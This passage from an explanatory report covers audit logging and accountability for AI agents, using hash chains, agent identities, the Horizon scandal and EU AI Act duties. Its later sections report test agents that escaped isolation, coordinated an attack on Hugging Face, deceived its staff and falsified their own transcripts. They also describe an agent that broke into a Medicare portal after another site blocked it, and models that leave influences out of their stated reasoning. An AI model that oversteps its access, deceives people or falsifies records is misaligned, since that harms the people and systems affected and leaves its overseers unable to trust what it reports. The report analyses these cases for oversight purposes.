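| Approver's authority | Approval rule 4, up to 1,000 euros, in force on 3 March | Attribution |
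| Legal basis | The section of the benefits statute that permits recovery | Attribution |
| Shown to the approver | Summary and tax record; she opened both | Provenance |
| Evidence used | Claim file (version 6) and tax record fetched at 09:58 | Provenance |
| Calculation | Paid 3,140 euros, entitled to 2,500, difference 640 | Provenance |
| Agent's stated reason | Claimant did not report her April income | Provenance, unverified |
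| Previous entry's hash | a94d… | Tamper evidence |
| This entry's hash | 30f2… | Tamper evidence |
| Signature | Made with the logging service's key | Tamper evidence |

An auditor can follow this record through all five layers of authority, from the caseworker down to the letter system. The approval covers an exact amount and text because an entry that read only "approved" would not show whether the agent changed the figure afterwards. The record also includes the approval rule in force on 3 March. If the agency lowers the caseworker's limit to 500 euros in June, an auditor who checks her March approval against the June rule will wrongly conclude that she exceeded her authority.

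The agent shouldn't write its own record. The approval system should log who approved the demand, and the letter system should log what was sent, both through a logging service that the agent can't edit. The service should also record refused attempts. A sub-agent that tries 30 times to send a demand without permission has done no harm yet, but the agency would want to know.

### How chained hashes reveal a change

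A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct different data that has the same hash.

In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

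Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demand 640 euros from claimant A | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pay 90 euros to claimant B | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | Demand 300 euros from claimant C | a94d | 30f2 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide a mistake by changing 640 to 460 in entry 1:

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets e5b8. The stored hash is 7c1e, so something has changed.
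2. To avoid this, the culprit replaces the stored hash with e5b8. But entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the two entries no longer match.
3. He corrects entry 2, which changes its hash, so entry 3 no longer matches either. He has to recalculate every entry to the end of the chain.
4. If he controls the whole log, he can do that in seconds, and the altered chain will be consistent. The last hash will no longer be 30f2, however. If the agency sends its last hash to the national audit office every evening, the auditor can compare the two and discover the change.

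The protection therefore depends on somebody outside the agency holding a copy of each day's hash. If Monday's hash matches and Tuesday's doesn't, the auditor knows that somebody altered Tuesday's entries, but not who did it or what the entries originally said. The auditor can't detect a change made on Tuesday afternoon before the agency sends that day's hash.

A chain also can't show that an entry was never written. In an incident report, OpenAI (2026) says it left out a setting when it split up a service in November 2025, so one of the new services silently dropped its audit-log events. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers in February 2026. The benefits agency could detect such gaps by comparing independent counts. If the letter system sent 212 demands today and the log contains 209,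 three entries are missing.

### What a digital signature proves

Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't identify who wrote an entry. A digital signature links an entry to its signer using two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce a signature from the entry. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the private key produced the signature and that the entry hasn't changed since.

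If the caseworker signs her approval with a key on her staff card, a valid signature proves that somebody or something with access to that key signed exactly this demand for 640 euros. She may still not have read the demand, it may be incorrect, or someone may have borrowed her card. The signature's date is also only as reliable as the clock that supplied it.

Audit trails aim to provide what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means that the responsible party can't credibly deny an action or claim that somebody else did it. Bucci and Lu add that the value of such evidence depends on how an organisation creates, protects, keeps and releases its records, as well as on the technology. If an agent can use the caseworker's key at any time, she can credibly deny responsibility for anything it signs.

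### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to give an agent access to a claims database is to let it log in as an employee. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common but bad, because it creates gaps in accountability.

At the benefits agency, the log would list both the caseworker's decisions and the agent's under her name. She could face blame for a demand she never saw, or blame the agent for one she sent herself. The agent would also gain every permission she has, including some unrelated to its task. If it misbehaved, the agency couldn't cut off its access without locking her out too.

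NIST's alternative is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind them to the user or system that operates it. An auditor needs the identifier to see that agent 12, rather than the caseworker, sent the demand, and the binding to see who agent 12 was working for. Credentials should be short-lived, because anyone who gets hold of a permanent key can use it, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and even in logs.

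NIST warns that human approval doesn't close the gap either. If the caseworker approves requests by reflex, the log shows a valid approval but is poor evidence that she made a decision.

NIST is still working out how to log agents' actions and trace them to the people who authorised them. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, how to link each action to a human authorisation, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) had published a summary of the responses and was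 still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

The project starts with agents inside an organisation and leaves out those that arrive from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start because an employer can issue identities to its own agents, while the owner of a public website can't do this for the agents that visit it.

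### From records to accountability

Companies often present an audit trail as if it made somebody accountable. On Bovens's account, where an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, that takes several more steps:

1. The record correctly shows what the agent did and who authorised it.
2. It therefore identifies somebody who can fairly be asked to explain the action.
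3. A forum obtains the record, reads it and understands it.
4. The forum can question that person or body and get an answer.
5. It can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.
6. So somebody is accountable for the action.

Premise 1 is mostly an engineering problem. Premise 2 is harder, because many people contribute to what an organisation does. Bovens describes four ways to choose the actor. A forum can hold accountable the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for their own part. For the 640-euro demand, that could mean the agency, its head, the whole recovery team, or the caseworker who approved the demand and the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions, each for their own part.

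Only the last of these needs detailed attribution. A court can order the agency to cancel a wrongful demand without knowing which employee approved it. A claimant's right to redress therefore shouldn't depend on whether the agency can identify that employee. Otherwise, an agency with bad records would be better off than one with good records.

Premises 3 to 5 don't follow from the quality of the record. Suppose the agency keeps a perfect entry for each of the agent's 400 proposals a day. If its one internal auditor reads ten a day, 97.5 per cent of the entries go unread. She might still notice that the agent misreads a certain kind of payslip. But if she can only write to a manager who is free to ignore her, the agent can go on misreading payslips even though every mistake is recorded.

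### Horizon: when a record stood in for proof

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when premise 1 is false and the people in charge refuse to doubt it. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, entered their sales and cash under their own user names. When Horizon showed that a branch had less cash than it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

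Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's report in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The case against a sub-postmaster typically depended on a chain of inferences:

1. Horizon contained certain entries under her user name.
2. So she had made them.
3. So the cash was really missing.
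4. So she had taken it or covered up the loss.

The High Court examined the Horizon system in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. An entry in a sub-postmaster's accounts therefore didn't prove that she had made it. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

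One Horizon bug was named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington. In 2015 a sub-postmistress there recorded the arrival of 8,000 pounds in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same cash four times. The accounts then showed 32,000 pounds, so 24,000 pounds that had never existed seemed to be missing. This happened even though the record of who had pressed the key was correct.

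In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 sub-postmasters. It held that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable computer system as "an incontrovertible loss" and had in effect left them to prove their innocence. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters needed detailed data from Fujitsu to challenge that presumption, and in many cases the Post Office never obtained it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

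Hash chains would have done little for the Dalmellington sub-postmistress, because they would have preserved all four entries as Horizon made them. They could have exposed later edits by Fujitsu's staff, but only if someone independent had held the hashes. Separate identities for support staff would have helped more, as would a right for the accused to see the raw data and the list of known errors.

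An agency that lets an AI agent work under a caseworker's name risks the same mistake, even though Horizon wasn't an AI system. The agency's log would tie hundreds of decisions a day to her, and she would be the obvious moral crumple zone when some turned out to be wrong. The inquiry found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. A record is safest to use as evidence when the organisation that keeps it is also willing to check whether it is wrong.

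### What METR could reconstruct after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what outside researchers could learn from the records. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

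OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers identified the agent that started the board on 8 July and worked out which agents gave tasks to which. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In 9 of 30 random transcripts, the agent had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. To test how complete their data was, they tried to trace 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

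That attributes the attack to agents well, but it doesn't identify a person who authorised it, and nothing suggests that anyone did. The chain of assignments leads to an agent that had no authority to assign work. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One deceived Hugging Face's staff about a change it proposed to their code. An AI system that helped with the investigation partly excused this because the agent had approval from the message board, but that approval came from other agents. The human decision behind these events was OpenAI's decision to run the test, so OpenAI has to answer for them.

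The records also had weaknesses:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate those. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications that the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
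- Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the researchers left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and couldn't exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

The falsified entries are the strongest argument for keeping the log where an agent cannot write to it, since signing a false entry afterwards would only certify false information. Relying on AI to read the records is harder to avoid, but using a second model from another company and having people review a larger sample would reduce the risk.

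OpenAI also chose which period the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The company also shared far more data than it had to. Still, oversight is weak when reviewers need permission from the organisation under review to read its records. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

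### The Medicare portal and 92 days

Less than a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicines in an internal test. After another health agency's site blocked it from some data, the agent got into the Medicare portal and copied public and non-public files. The copied data consisted of totals and internal file information, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

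Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament in November 2026:

| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
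| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government's first account dated the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because it was early morning in Australia and still the previous day in California. This is a good reason to record times in UTC.

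OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions from the start, but nobody noticed the intrusion until a review of billions of past runs. Services Australia also had logs, but checked them only after learning from the e-mail what to look for. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

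The next 29 days had a different cause. OpenAI knew about the access but did not tell the portal's owner because, Kwon explained, it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have given a warning with partial information. The company then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checked once a day. The government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office, so faster action by OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem.

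Parliament acted as a forum in Bovens's sense. It questioned Kwon, and he had to admit in public that the response "was not good enough". But it could do so only because OpenAI had reported itself. On 10 November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted the recommendations of an urgent review. There were 18, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful acts, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) notes that the government's statement didn't specify the deadlines, the penalties or what counts as a model acting out of control.

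Searching old records is also expensive. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said that its review of about 50 petabytes of data was costing more than 500,000 US dollars a day. It told the hearing's committee that it would welcome compulsory reporting. It now monitors its models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another intrusion, Infobae reports. An alarm while the agent is acting is usually more useful than a search two months later, though it will only catch behaviour that somebody thought to look for.

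### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category will include systems used for benefits decisions once the postponed duties take effect. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise it in use.

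Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. A regulator can demand access to a provider's logs. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Medicare access would probably not have counted as a serious incident even in Europe, because the Act reserves the term for outcomes such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

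Article 12 leaves the contents of the log open for most systems. It is specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It sets no such list for a benefits agent, so an agency could keep logs that reveal faults in the software without recording who authorised each demand. Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains or signatures.

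Six months is also a short time to keep records about a debt. Under Robodebt, the Australian government asked people to explain income from years earlier, and a claimant in the same position would need the agency's records from that time. National rules on public records may require the agency to keep them for longer. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An agency can hardly provide that explanation if it has deleted the provenance.

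### Stated reasons and actual ones

In the record of the 640-euro demand, the agent's stated reason is that the claimant did not report her April income. A language model can produce a sentence like this whether or not that income influenced its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. But the results show that a fluent explanation can leave out something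 that changed the model's answer.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR learned much of what it knows about their aims from that reasoning. An auditor has more reason to believe reasoning that reveals misconduct than reasoning that justifies a decision, since an agent would write the justification whether or not it had misbehaved.

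The agency can also test the agent's stated reason by running the same case again without the April income. If the agent still proposes to demand 640 euros, its stated reason wasn't what decided the case. The agency needs the exact versions of the model and instructions used in the original run, and it should repeat the test several times because a language model may give different answers to the same input. People's stated reasons can be unreliable too, but the agency can't rerun a caseworker's decision with one fact removed.

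### What detailed logs expose

A record that shows which documents the caseworker opened, and when, helps establish whether she really reviewed the demand. It also lets her manager compare her speed with her colleagues' and count her breaks. If she expects this, she may open every document for show or approve cases faster to improve her figures, which would make the record worse evidence of how carefully she checks. The agency could let auditors use the data to test whether its review process works but keep it out of individual performance assessments. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that requirement doesn't determine how employers may use the system's logs.

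Claimants have more to lose from a detailed log, because full provenance for one decision might include a medical report, a bank statement and the address of a women's refuge. If the log contains copies, anyone who can read it can see this information, including engineers looking for a fault. The log can instead hold a reference and a hash for each document, while the documents stay in the claim file under its stricter access rules. An auditor with permission can open the file and use the hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent saw.

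This also helps when the law requires the agency to delete personal data. Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain would look like tampering, but if the entry contains only a hash, the agency can delete the document and leave the chain intact. A plain hash doesn't always protect privacy, because someone could work out a short item such as a date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matched. To prevent this, the agency can add a long random number to the data before calculating the hash, store that number with the document, and delete both together. After that, nobody can check what the agent saw, so the agency shouldn't delete anything until the claimant's time to appeal has run out.
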